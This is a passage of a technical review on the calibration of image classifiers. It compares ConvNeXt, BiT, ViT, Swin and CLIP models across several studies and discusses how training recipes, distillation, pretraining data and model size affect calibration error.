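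Their solution was to leave every training recipe unchanged and compare the models as practitioners would use them. They took 13 trained models from timm, a public library: six BiTs, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swins. All were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, so every family had the same pretraining data. They tested the models on the ordinary ImageNet validation images, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but not on ImageNet-C. They did not apply temperature scaling. The table gives their results in per cent.

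| Model | Accuracy, ordinary images | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, V2 | ECE, R | ECE, Sketch | ECE, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 | 3.49 | 8.49 | 15.50 | 24.87 | 42.94 |
| BiT-R50x3 | 77.92 | 6.56 | 13.13 | 14.65 | 28.55 | 34.48 |
| BiT-R101x1 | 75.85 | 5.10 | 10.21 | 12.24 | 24.37 | 36.68 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 78.20 | 7.63 | 14.44 | 15.80 | 30.67 | 32.92 |
| BiT-R152x2 | 78.00 | 6.37 | 12.14 | 15.38 | 28.41 | 32.25 |
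| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16 | 9.38 | 15.75 | 15.32 | 31.45 | 29.93 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.53 | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.57 | 8.85 | 8.28 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.29 | 2.27 | 3.72 | 3.00 | 10.31 | 7.57 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.58 | 2.38 | 4.00 | 2.92 | 11.16 | 7.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.01 | 1.40 | 4.71 | 5.21 | 13.02 | 22.89 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 | 1.81 | 5.34 | 3.07 | 10.67 | 11.99 |
| Swin-B | 84.71 | 8.40 | 4.92 | 2.18 | 7.75 | 8.77 |
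| Swin-L | 85.83 | 5.50 | 3.03 | 2.14 | 8.72 | 6.19 |

On ordinary images the two ViTs have the lowest ECE, which agrees with the 2021 result. Their ECE is about one percentage point lower than ConvNeXt's. The Swins, which also use attention, are much worse than ConvNeXt here and no better than several of the BiTs.

The ViTs lose their lead under shift. ConvNeXt-B has the lowest ECE on ImageNet-V2, Swin-L on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and Swin-B on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/16 has an ECE of 22.89%, compared with 8.28% for ConvNeXt-B and 8.77% for Swin-B, though the three models have nearly the same number of parameters (86 to 88 million).

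That comparison overstates the advantage of ConvNeXt and Swin, because this ViT-B/16 is a weak model. Its accuracy on ordinary images is more than seven points below ConvNeXt-B's, and it gets only 24% of ImageNet-A right, against 53% for ConvNeXt-B and 50% for Swin-B. With accuracy that low, a high ECE is hard to avoid. ViT-L/16 is closer in accuracy to the other two, and its ECE on ImageNet-A is 11.99%. Its ECE is also higher than theirs on the other three shifted sets, by between half a point and three points. So in these data ViT is worse calibrated under shift, but by much less than the 15-point gap suggests. There are also exceptions, since ViT-L/16 is slightly better calibrated than ConvNeXt-XL on ImageNet-Sketch.

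Neither explanation fits this pattern. If attention improved calibration, ViT and Swin should both be better calibrated than ConvNeXt. But ConvNeXt lies between them on ordinary images, and on the shifted sets it is level with Swin and mostly ahead of ViT. If weak spatial assumptions improved calibration, ViT should be the best calibrated of the three. On the shifted sets the order is closer to the reverse. Swin and ConvNeXt, whose layers each combine only nearby positions, are generally better calibrated than ViT.

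The main reservation about these figures is that they were obtained without temperature scaling. A network that is underconfident on ordinary images can have a lower ECE on shifted ones, because shift tends to push networks toward overconfidence, which offsets the original error. Minderer and colleagues had warned about this for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. Swin-B's ECE of 8.40% on ordinary images and 2.18% on ImageNet-R is consistent with underconfidence. Pinto and colleagues do not report whether Swin-B was underconfident on ordinary images, but underconfidence there may explain part of its success under shift.

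They also ran a smaller comparison of ConvNeXt and Swin with no pretraining beyond ImageNet, and the two had similar calibration error on the shifted sets. ECE was 5.55% for ConvNeXt-B and 5.29% for Swin-B on ImageNet-V2, 8.18% and 8.72% on ImageNet-R, 22.78% and 22.83% on ImageNet-Sketch, and 22.55% and 20.43% on ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues draw no conclusions from this because they had no other strong models to compare. Still, the test compares convolution with windowed attention in networks of similar size, accuracy and training data, and the largest difference in ECE is about two points.

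### The "no clear winner" conclusion

Pinto and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because no model had the best calibration on every test set, and either a transformer or a convolutional network could come first depending on the set. They also report that the most accurate convolutional network, ConvNeXt-XL, was better calibrated on ordinary images than the most accurate transformer, Swin-L (2.38% calibration error against 5.50%). This result depends on choosing the transformer by accuracy. The best-calibrated transformer, ViT-B/16, had lower calibration error on these images than every ConvNeXt.

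"No clear winner" fairly describes the comparison between ConvNeXt and the transformers, but it would be misleading about BiT, which had a higher ECE than ConvNeXt in every column of the table. The sample is also small, with only one trained network per model, so a half-point difference between two models could easily come from the randomness of training.

The conclusion also covers two other tasks. The first is recognising images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, where the best ConvNeXt and the best ViT were within a point of each other. The second is using confidence to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The score for this task is 1 when confidence separates the two perfectly, 0 when it does no better than chance, and negative when the network is more confident in its mistakes. ViT-L/16 scored highest on ordinary images (0.76), followed by ConvNeXt-XL (0.74).

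On ImageNet-R, 12 of the 13 models had negative scores, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign that a low ECE can hide serious faults. These scores are doubtful, though. ConvNeXt-B has an ECE of 2.57% on ImageNet-R, so its accuracy is close to its confidence in nearly every bin. Its more confident predictions must therefore be right more often, and a clearly negative score should be impossible unless almost all the confidences are alike. Swin-L's score on the same set also went from 0.37 to −0.25 when they prepared the images slightly differently, although its accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. The ECE figures do not have this problem, and calibration error computed with adaptive bins gave nearly the same values.

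Other comparisons of convolutional networks with transformers have mixed results, which depend partly on which convolutional network they include. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that ConvNeXt is better calibrated than ViT when both are trained on labels. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) supports the 2021 ranking, but its convolutional network is a ResNet. That study changed the brightness of 1,000 validation images by up to 50% in either direction and measured calibration without using bins. ViT had lower calibration error than the ResNet at every brightness. This confirms the ResNet's disadvantage with a different measure, though that disadvantage was already well established.

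*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 models on nine quality measures, including calibration. Training on ImageNet-21K instead of the smaller ImageNet improved calibration in both convolutional networks and transformers. Comparing the two designs is therefore fair only if both had similar pretraining data, as the 13 models of Pinto and colleagues did.

### The simplicity-bias experiment

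Researchers who credit self-attention usually argue that it lets every part of an image influence every other, so a transformer can use the whole object and learn features that survive a change of style or background, while a convolutional network relies on local shortcuts. Pinto and colleagues tested this with an experiment that earlier researchers had designed for convolutional networks. It measures simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the easiest clue that works and ignore the rest.

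They made two classes of composite pictures, each picture joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. For example, one class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digit was visually much simpler. They fine-tuned all 13 models on these pictures for three passes through the data, and every model reached 100% accuracy.

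Then they randomized one half at a time, so that it no longer predicted the label. A model relying on the digit would stay accurate with random photographs but fall to 50%, the level of guessing, with random digits. A model using both halves would lose some accuracy in both tests. Twelve of the 13 models scored at least 99.6% with random photographs and between 48% and 49% with random digits, so they had ignored the photographs almost completely. The exception, ViT-L/16, scored 95.7% and 52.8%, which indicates a slight reliance on the photographs. Attention maps for ViT-B/16 showed no particular focus in the first layer and increasing focus on the digit in later layers.

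Two further tests used more natural pictures. The first replaced the background of each photograph with one from either the same class or a random class, and measured how much lower accuracy was with the random-class backgrounds. The drop was 2.9 to 3.6 points for the ConvNeXts, 4.0 to 4.3 for the ViTs, about 4.5 for the Swins and 4.5 to 7.0 for the BiTs. The second used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ViT-L/16 was clearly the best at identifying the shape, with 47% accuracy, but ViT-B/16 (31%) was no better than ConvNeXt-B, and both Swins scored slightly lower.

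These experiments are good evidence against the idea that attention by itself makes a network use richer or more robust features. They are only indirect evidence about calibration, because Pinto and colleagues did not measure confidence in any of them. The composite pictures are also an extreme case. The digit predicted the label perfectly in training, so the loss did not reward a model for learning the photograph as well, and it is not obvious that a good model should have. Still, if transformers take the same shortcuts as convolutional networks, there is less reason to expect attention to improve calibration under shift by making confidence fall more appropriately when a shortcut stops working.

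### Medical images

The strongest results in favour of convolution come from outside ImageNet. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, began with six trained networks, one for each of six architectures:

| Architecture | Type | Pretraining beyond ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet-22K, with labels |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-21K, with labels |
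| Swin-S3-B | Transformer | None |
| BEiT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-22K, by predicting hidden parts of images, then with labels |
| EVA-S/14 | Transformer | ImageNet-22K, by predicting hidden parts of images |

(ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-22K are two names for the full ImageNet collection.)

One network per architecture is weak evidence for claims about architecture, especially when the pretraining differs as much as this. Two studies of ConvNeXt-B, for example, got different results. Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.4% on ordinary ImageNet images, worse than the 3.8% of their ViT, while Pinto and colleagues had measured 2.87% for a ConvNeXt-B that also had full ImageNet pretraining. Whether the difference comes from the particular network or the measurement, neither figure can be taken to represent ConvNeXt in general.

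For the medical part of the study they used four of the six: ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT. The four datasets were

- 780 ultrasound images of breast tissue, to classify as benign or malignant
- 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions of seven types
- 109,309 scans of the retina by optical coherence tomography (OCT), in four classes
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia

Hekler and colleagues replaced the last layer of each network and trained only that layer for a few epochs. They then trained the whole network, using lower learning rates in the early layers to preserve what those layers had learned on ImageNet. They chose the settings by cross-validated accuracy, without considering calibration.

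On all four datasets, ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues call the calibration advantage substantial, but they show the ECE values only in charts, so its exact size is unclear. The ResNet result is the most interesting because ResNet was the oldest of the four designs and had the least pretraining, with 1.3 million images against about 14 million for the others. Pretraining volume therefore cannot explain why it beat the two transformers.

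The tests of shift used only the skin images, with 15 artificial corruptions at five severities. Some were general, such as noise and blur, and others imitated faults of real clinical photographs, such as black corners or characters printed on the image. ECE rose along with the error rate for all four networks. BEiT lost the least accuracy and its ECE rose the least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy throughout, well ahead of ResNet. ConvNeXt's rank on clean skin images thus held up reasonably well under corruption.

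Hekler and colleagues attribute the advantage to three features of convolutional networks. The networks extract patterns at several scales, they carry over from ImageNet an ability to detect edges and textures that is useful in any picture, and their bias towards local patterns suits medical images where the diagnosis depends on subtle details in a standard view. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the transformers' method of cutting the image into patches may transfer less well.

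This is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have done so with Swin, which was among the six networks on ImageNet but not among the four on the medical datasets. Swin is a transformer that works at several scales and attends to small neighbourhoods. On the medical images, it should do nearly as well as ConvNeXt if local patterns and multiple scales are what matter, but should be nearer to ViT if convolution matters.

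The explanation also accounts for accuracy better than for calibration. Detecting edges well would help a network classify lesions correctly, but it would not necessarily make the network's confidence match its accuracy. Accuracy and calibration went together in the medical results, so the convolutional networks may have been better calibrated mainly because the task was easier for them. Measurement bias could add to their advantage, because estimates of ECE are biased upward when bins hold few images, and Minderer and colleagues showed that this bias is smaller for more accurate models. Hekler and colleagues use 15 bins. Even if all 780 breast images had been in the test set, a bin would hold 52 on average, and at 85% accuracy chance alone would shift a bin's accuracy by about five percentage points. There are enough retinal scans to make this a minor concern for them.

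Another possible explanation is the shortage of data, which put transformers at a disadvantage in the experiments of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. That disadvantage could be large with 780 ultrasound images. Scarcity is an incomplete explanation, because the convolutional networks also did better on the 109,309 retinal scans, although that dataset is still less than a tenth the size of ImageNet. If scarcity does contribute, the spatial assumptions of convolution affect calibration in the opposite direction from the one proposed in 2021. They help when data are limited and may make little difference when data are plentiful.

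Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that they describe these patterns without establishing their causes, but they argue that architecture does not explain the behaviour under shift. On ImageNet, the calibration of the newer networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, improved or stayed stable as the images got worse, but this pattern disappeared on the skin images. Since the designs were the same in both cases, they conclude that the pattern came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images.

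### Architecture without convolution as the cause

ConvNeXt is evidence only against Minderer and colleagues' speculation that spatial assumptions are the part of architecture that matters. Their main claim was about architecture in general, and the same results arguably support it, because BiT and ConvNeXt are both convolutional but very far apart in calibration.

Pinto and colleagues' comparison includes three models of similar size: BiT-R50x3 (217 million parameters), ConvNeXt-L (196 million) and Swin-L (195 million). Their ECEs are 14.65%, 3.00% and 2.14% on ImageNet-R, and 34.48%, 7.57% and 6.19% on ImageNet-A. The two convolutional networks, BiT and ConvNeXt, differ by 12 and 27 points, while ConvNeXt and the transformer differ by about one. The standard preprocessing that Pinto and colleagues used for every model suited BiT badly and inflates the gap, but with its own preprocessing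 BiT-R50x3 still has an ECE of 8.51% on ImageNet-R and 11.66% on ImageNet-A. The medical study has a similar pair, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and ConvNeXt does much better on corrupted skin images.

The 2021 ranking may be correct, but the explanation for it may be wrong. ResNet and ConvNeXt differ in filter size, in how they normalise the values passing through them and in their activation function, the simple nonlinear step applied after each weighted sum. ConvNeXt follows transformers in all three. Pinto and colleagues suggest, again as speculation, that such components may have closed the gap without attention. Layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each position, gives this idea some support. ViT, Mixer, Swin and ConvNeXt all use it and BiT doesn't, a division that matches the results under shift better than attention or convolution does.

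The weak point of the reply is that ConvNeXt borrowed components from the transformers and, as Pinto and colleagues point out, also has a training recipe very close to theirs, while BiT does not. Comparing BiT with the other four designs therefore compares recipes as well as architectures, which was also a problem in the 2021 comparison of BiT with ViT and Mixer. Training a BiT with ConvNeXt's recipe, and a ConvNeXt with BiT's, would show how much of the gap comes from each, but neither Pinto and colleagues nor Hekler and colleagues did this. Hekler and colleagues note that separating the factors would require training many large networks from scratch.

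## The same architecture trained in different ways

Comparing networks that share a design and differ only in training isolates the effect of the training recipe better than comparing BiT with ConvNeXt. Such networks can differ in ECE by more than the families did on ordinary images in 2021, so the 2021 ranking of families may not mostly reflect architecture.

### Two groups of vision transformers

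The largest body of evidence is the survey by Galil and colleagues of 523 classifiers from the public libraries timm and torchvision. They measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins. They tested only ordinary ImageNet images, so their findings about training recipes apply directly only to in-distribution calibration.

They also measured ranking, meaning how reliably a classifier assigns higher confidence to its correct predictions than to its wrong ones. A classifier can do well on ranking and badly on calibration, or the reverse. For example, a classifier that is right 40% of the time, with 60% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong, ranks its predictions perfectly but has an ECE of 40%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and always has 95% confidence has an ECE of 0 but no ability to rank.

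*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), an earlier version of the survey with 484 models, called ViT "by far the most superior architecture" on every measure. The 2023 version limited the claim to some ViTs. One group of 31 had better ECE and ranking than any other kind of model in the survey, at every model size. The best calibrated of them, the tiny ViT-T/16, had an ECE of 0.54%. A second group of 26 ViTs, trained with other recipes, had no such advantage.

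The better group includes ViTs trained with the original recipe of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The ViTs in the 2021 comparison were evidently trained with the same recipe. If that comparison had used ViTs from the second group, transformers might not have appeared better calibrated.

Galil and colleagues compared seven of the recipes setting by setting to find the cause. In the table below, DeiT is a recipe for training ViTs on ImageNet alone, and DeiT3 is its successor. SAM is an optimiser that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Warm-up is the initial phase of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Dropout here applies during training, not prediction. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area.

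| Recipe | ImageNet-21K pretraining | Optimiser | Batch size | Warm-up (epochs) | Dropout | CutMix | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | Yes | AdamW | 4,096 | 3.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| ViT with tuned augmentation | Yes | AdamW | 4,096 | 3.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| ViT with SAM | No | SAM | 4,096 | 3.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeiT | No | LAMB | 1,024 | 5 | No | Yes | No |
| DeiT3 | No | LAMB | 2,048 | 5 | No | Yes | No |
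| DeiT3, pretrained | Yes | LAMB | 2,048 | 5 | No | Yes | No |
| torchvision | No | AdamW | 512 | 30 | No | Yes | No |

They ruled out pretraining as the explanation because pretrained models fall on both sides of the split. They also compared eight pairs of DeiT3 models that differ only in whether they had ImageNet-21K pretraining, and report that it improved ECE by 0.01, which they call slight. If that figure is on the same scale as the 0.0054 they report for the best ViT, the improvement is one percentage point, which is not obviously slight because it is about the size of the transformers' lead on ordinary images in 2021. Pretraining still can't explain the split, although the case against it is a little weaker for calibration than for ranking, because ranking is what they praise in the SAM models.

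The optimiser doesn't explain the difference between the successful and unsuccessful recipes either, since AdamW appears in both groups. Nor does label smoothing, which all but one of the seven recipes use at about the same strength. Galil and colleagues also dismissed advanced augmentation, because two of the successful recipes didn't use it. That left only batch size, and they doubted that a twofold difference could have so large an effect.

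However, warm-up length, dropout and CutMix separate the two groups as cleanly as batch size does. The well-calibrated ViTs trained without augmentation show that it isn't necessary for good calibration, but augmentation could still be what worsens calibration in the other group. CutMix is a plausible candidate. A network trained on pictures that are 70% one class and 30% another learns to divide its probability between them, and could then be underconfident on ordinary pictures.

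This is only a guess based on seven recipes. Three of the four unsuccessful ones belong to the DeiT line, so their settings were not chosen independently, and with about twenty settings to compare, a few could differ between the successful and unsuccessful recipes by chance. Training one ViT with the original recipe plus CutMix, and another with the DeiT3 recipe minus CutMix, would test the guess directly, but Galil and colleagues trained no models themselves. They ended by asking whether ViT has an "architectural secret" that shows up only under certain recipes, or whether the recipes contain an unidentified ingredient that would help other networks too.

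Part of the better group's lead may come from average confidence. Galil and colleagues write that these ViTs keep their lead after temperature scaling, which they fitted on 5,000 images and tested on the other 45,000. In the appendix, though, they say only that ViTs are still among the best, and that the fastest versions of HardCoRe-NAS, a family of convolutional networks found by automated search, became the best calibrated.

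### Distillation

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that had the same architecture and differed in only one training method. These pairs are better evidence about training recipes than a comparison of whole families, because a difference in calibration within a pair can't come from the architecture. The methods were distillation, adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), plain pretraining on ImageNet-21K, and training on weakly labelled or unlabelled images. Distillation improved ECE the most.

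In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an already trained teacher network. An ordinary label for a picture of a Persian cat assigns 100% to that class, while a teacher might assign 84% to "Persian cat" and 11% to "lynx". Distillation often improved the student's calibration a great deal, even when the teacher was much worse calibrated than the student became, so the student isn't simply copying good calibration from its teacher.

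Some of the pairs came from pruning, in which developers remove parts of a network and then distil the original into the smaller version. The pruned networks did better than their teachers. Their size changed along with their training, but networks pruned without distillation did not improve, so distillation seems to be responsible. Distilling from the unpruned version tended to improve either ECE or ranking, but not both, while distilling from a different teacher tended to improve both.

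Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation helps, and consider this perhaps the most interesting of their open questions. A teacher's probabilities may stop the student from pushing its confidence towards 100%, which the ordinary loss rewards once the student classifies the training images correctly. But distillation does not explain the two groups of ViTs. The original ViT recipe did not use it, and four distilled DeiT models still fell outside the better group.

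The size of the benefit is unclear because the results are in charts and the number of pairs varied by method. One of the distillation recipes also included ImageNet-21K pretraining. More importantly, the benefit may not hold on shifted images. Distillation modifies a given design, as do the corrections that Ovadia and colleagues studied, and they found that gains on ordinary images often didn't carry over to shifted ones. Some training methods do help under shift. Across eight classification tasks with natural shifts, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that label smoothing combined with a penalty on very confident outputs gave the best calibrated raw probabilities.

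### ConvNeXt against a ViT with a newer recipe

In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu wanted a fairer comparison than ResNet against ViT. They used a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16 of nearly equal size (89 and 87 million parameters), with the same ImageNet-21K pretraining and the same accuracy of 85.5%. They also tested two CLIP models of the same designs, trained on 400 million captioned images, which were 66.3% and 67.0% accurate on ImageNet. They measured ECE with 15 bins on ImageNet and ImageNet-R, without temperature scaling, and repeated this with larger models. The table gives ECE in per cent.

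| Network | Ordinary, Base | Ordinary, Large | Ordinary, Huge | ImageNet-R, Base | ImageNet-R, Large | ImageNet-R, Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, labels | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| ViT, labels | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 14.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| ViT, CLIP | 7.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

Among the networks trained on labels, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE at every size, by one to two points. At the Small size, for example, the ECE on ordinary images was 2.2% against 3.4%. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2021 ranking to that study's use of older convolutional networks.

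That is probably half of the reason. They also used a different kind of ViT, a pretrained DeiT3, which they describe as the ViT architecture with an improved recipe. The recipe improved accuracy, but Galil and colleagues placed it outside the better group. The result is therefore good evidence that ConvNeXt is better calibrated than DeiT3, but weak evidence that it is better calibrated than ViT as an architecture. In the comparison by Pinto and colleagues, both ViTs had a lower ECE on ordinary images than any ConvNeXt.

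The networks trained on labels were slightly underconfident, so temperature scaling might narrow the gap between ConvNeXt and ViT or reverse it.

### The conflict over CLIP

The 2021 study found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Galil and colleagues similarly reported that CLIP models tended to be better calibrated than other models of their size, except ViTs. Their best CLIP model had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than 96% of the models in the survey, but it was not a pure CLIP classifier because it had an extra output layer trained on ImageNet labels. Vishniakov and colleagues, however, found that the two Base CLIP models they tested were clearly overconfident on both test sets.

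CLIP turns the picture into one vector and each class name into another. It computes the similarity between the picture's vector and each name's, multiplies the similarities by a scale learned in pretraining, and applies the softmax to get its confidence. Training never adjusts that scale to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the gap between confidence and ImageNet accuracy can vary a lot from one trained model to the next.

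The earlier studies used OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on a private collection called WIT. Vishniakov and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, with Base-size models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They suggest this difference as the likely explanation. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) also found that a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M was miscalibrated and that corrections fitted on held-out data greatly reduced the error.

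Direct tests support this explanation. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compared CLIP models that differed in training collection, amount of data and architecture. On a plot of accuracy against calibration under shift, models trained on WIT and LAION tended to fall in separate regions. Models trained on different subsets of LAION could have similar accuracy but different calibration. The study notes that the 2021 finding rested mainly on models trained on WIT. Its longer successor, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), identifies the source and quantity of training data as the key factors. It reports that CLIP models trained on an 80-million subset of LAION were markedly worse calibrated than standard classifiers.

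The table above also includes four Large and Huge CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images. On ordinary images, all four had a lower ECE than the label-trained network of the same design and size, a result Vishniakov and colleagues don't discuss. Their conclusion that label-trained networks are better calibrated than CLIP therefore holds on ordinary images only for the Base size, although on ImageNet-R it holds at every size. Size and training data both changed between Base and Large, so the table can't show which of them mattered.

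Much of the disagreement also disappears after temperature scaling. The longer CLIP study found that the scaled CLIP models were better calibrated than other models, and *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) reached a similar result under distribution shift with training sets of 3 million to 2 billion images. So the difference in training data probably explains most of the conflict, mainly by changing how overconfident the raw outputs are. It is less clear which property of the data matters. OpenAI's training set and LAION-400M both have about 400 million images, so size can't explain the difference between them, but the two groups of developers may have differed in more than the images they used.

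### Two figures for ConvNeXt-B

The three studies that measured both ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 on ordinary ImageNet images report different ECEs for each network and disagree about which is better calibrated. All the networks were pretrained on full ImageNet, and the ECEs were measured without temperature scaling.

| Study | ConvNeXt-B accuracy | ConvNeXt-B ECE | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
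| Pinto and colleagues | 85.5% | 2.9% | 78.0% | 1.4% |
| Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 2.5% | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| Hekler and colleagues | 86.2% | 9.4% | 81.8% | 3.8% |

The ViT figures are easier to understand, since the accuracies alone show that they come from three different trained networks. Pinto and colleagues and Vishniakov and colleagues probably tested the same ConvNeXt-B weights, released by ConvNeXt's developers, since their accuracies are identical and their ECEs nearly so. The 9.4% from Hekler and colleagues is the outlier.

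Binning does not explain the difference, because Pinto and colleagues got 2.8% with adaptive bins, and Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern across models with 25 and 50 bins as with 15. The choice of test images does not explain it either. Hekler and colleagues used a random 90% of the validation set, but leaving out a random 10% would typically change accuracy by only about 0.05 points, and the accuracies differ by 0.7 points. Fine-tuning on larger pictures is an unlikely cause, since Pinto and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned at 384 by 384 pixels, which reached 86.5% accuracy with an ECE of 3.2%.

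Test image size is a possible cause. Hugging Face's *Model card for convnext_base.fb_in1k*, which describes the ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet alone, lists 224 pixels for training and 288 for testing. If Hekler and colleagues followed a similar default for the pretrained version, their accuracy would probably be a little higher than at 224 pixels. Vishniakov and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 85.5% to 85.8% when they tested their ConvNeXt-B at 336 pixels. They didn't report the effect on ECE, so it is unclear whether larger test images could raise it by more than six points.

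Different weights are the other obvious possibility, because the timm library has several networks called ConvNeXt-B. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) used one that was pretrained with CLIP on LAION-2B and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas Hekler and colleagues describe theirs as pretrained on ImageNet-22K. The name "ConvNeXt-B" therefore doesn't identify a training recipe. Hekler and colleagues have published their networks' raw scores as *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025), with each file named after the timm model that produced it, so anyone can identify the weights and recompute the ECE.

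Whatever the cause, it mainly affects average confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so the network that Pinto and colleagues tested must have had an average confidence between about 83% and 88%. Hekler and colleagues report that theirs was systematically underconfident, so its average confidence was about 77%. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, but their average confidence differs by about six points or more. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Hekler and colleagues' network from 9.4% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.1% of the scaled ViT in the same study, so which architecture was better calibrated also depended on whether temperature scaling was applied.

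### When a difference belongs to the architecture

Across the three studies, the ECE of ConvNeXt-B ranges from 2.5% to 9.4% and that of ViT-B/16 from 1.4% to 4.3%. Both ranges are wider than most of the differences that researchers have tried to explain by architecture.

Crediting architecture for a difference in calibration is more reasonable when the models share training data and a training objective. The OpenCLIP models come closest to this, because the ConvNeXt and ViT at each size were trained on the same dataset in the same way and reached similar accuracy. ConvNeXt's ECE was 0.8 to 1.4 points lower than ViT's on the two test sets with LAION-2B, but about a point higher on both with LAION-400M. Architecture may well have had an effect, but it was small and changed direction with the data or the model size. Even these pairs are not fully controlled, since Vishniakov and colleagues used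 already trained models and could not control the number or quality of images used to train each one.

Training every architecture with the same recipe would not settle every question because, as Pinto and colleagues objected, a recipe can suit one design better than another. An alternative is to compare each architecture at its best recipe. On that basis, there is a good case that ViTs are the best calibrated on ordinary images, since no other model in a survey of 523 matched the better group of ViTs before temperature scaling. But the survey was done before the timm library added ConvNeXt, and most of its other architectures came with their own recipes, so it can't show whether they would do as well with the original ViT recipe.

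The difference in calibration between the two groups of ViTs is hard to reconcile with the 2021 suggestion that architecture is a major determinant of calibration. A weaker version of the claim could still be true if some architectures can't be well calibrated with any training recipe. Training a ConvNeXt with the settings common to the better-calibrated ViTs would test this. If its ECE fell to the level of the best ViTs, the improvement would be due to the recipe.

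## Whether larger models are better or worse calibrated

In 2017, larger networks seemed to be worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same design. Later studies have found that increasing size can improve or worsen calibration, sometimes for the same design. The 2021 argument for architecture holds in either case, because the only fact about size it relies on is that enlarging a model doesn't move it onto another family's curve of accuracy against ECE.

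### What counts as a larger model

The size of a network can mean its number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), the computation it needs for one image, its depth (the number of layers) or its width (the number of filters or features per layer). These measures grow at different rates. Going from BiT-R50x1 to BiT-R101x1 roughly doubles the depth and raises the parameter count from 25.5 to 44.5 million. Tripling the width of the 50-layer network raises the count to 217 million, because there are three times as many filters and each filter reads three times as many features.

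Parameter count can be a misleading measure of model size. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 have about 305 and 307 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about 61 billion operations per image and ViT-L/32 about 15 billion. This is because ViT-L/16 splits each image into 196 patches and ViT-L/32 into only 49, and the same weights process every patch. Pinto and colleagues, who give these figures, add that ViT-L/32 is less accurate and less robust than ViT-B/32, which has less than a third as many parameters. Minderer and colleagues avoided the problem by ordering the models in each family by approximate pretraining computation.

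Parameter counts are even less useful for comparing different families, so comparisons of size are safest within one family. ConvNeXt-B has 88 million parameters and is more accurate on ordinary images than BiT-R152x4, which has 936 million. Pinto and colleagues also tried two learning-theory complexity measures calculated from the trained weights and found them no better than parameter counts. One of them, Path-Norm, gave values between 72 and 298 for the BiTs and between −1 and 1 for all the other pretrained models. For Swin-B, it was 0.04 with ImageNet-21K pretraining and −315 without it, although the design was identical.

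### The 2017 experiments and their explanation

Guo and colleagues first compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images in 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer convolutional network, had an ECE of 4.85%, and a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. These networks differ in much more than size, so the researchers also varied the depth of ResNets with 64 filters per layer and, separately, the width (number of filters per layer) of 14-layer ResNets. ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, and even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

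The proposed explanation is that a larger network can push the training loss lower. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, so the larger network ends up more overconfident on new images.

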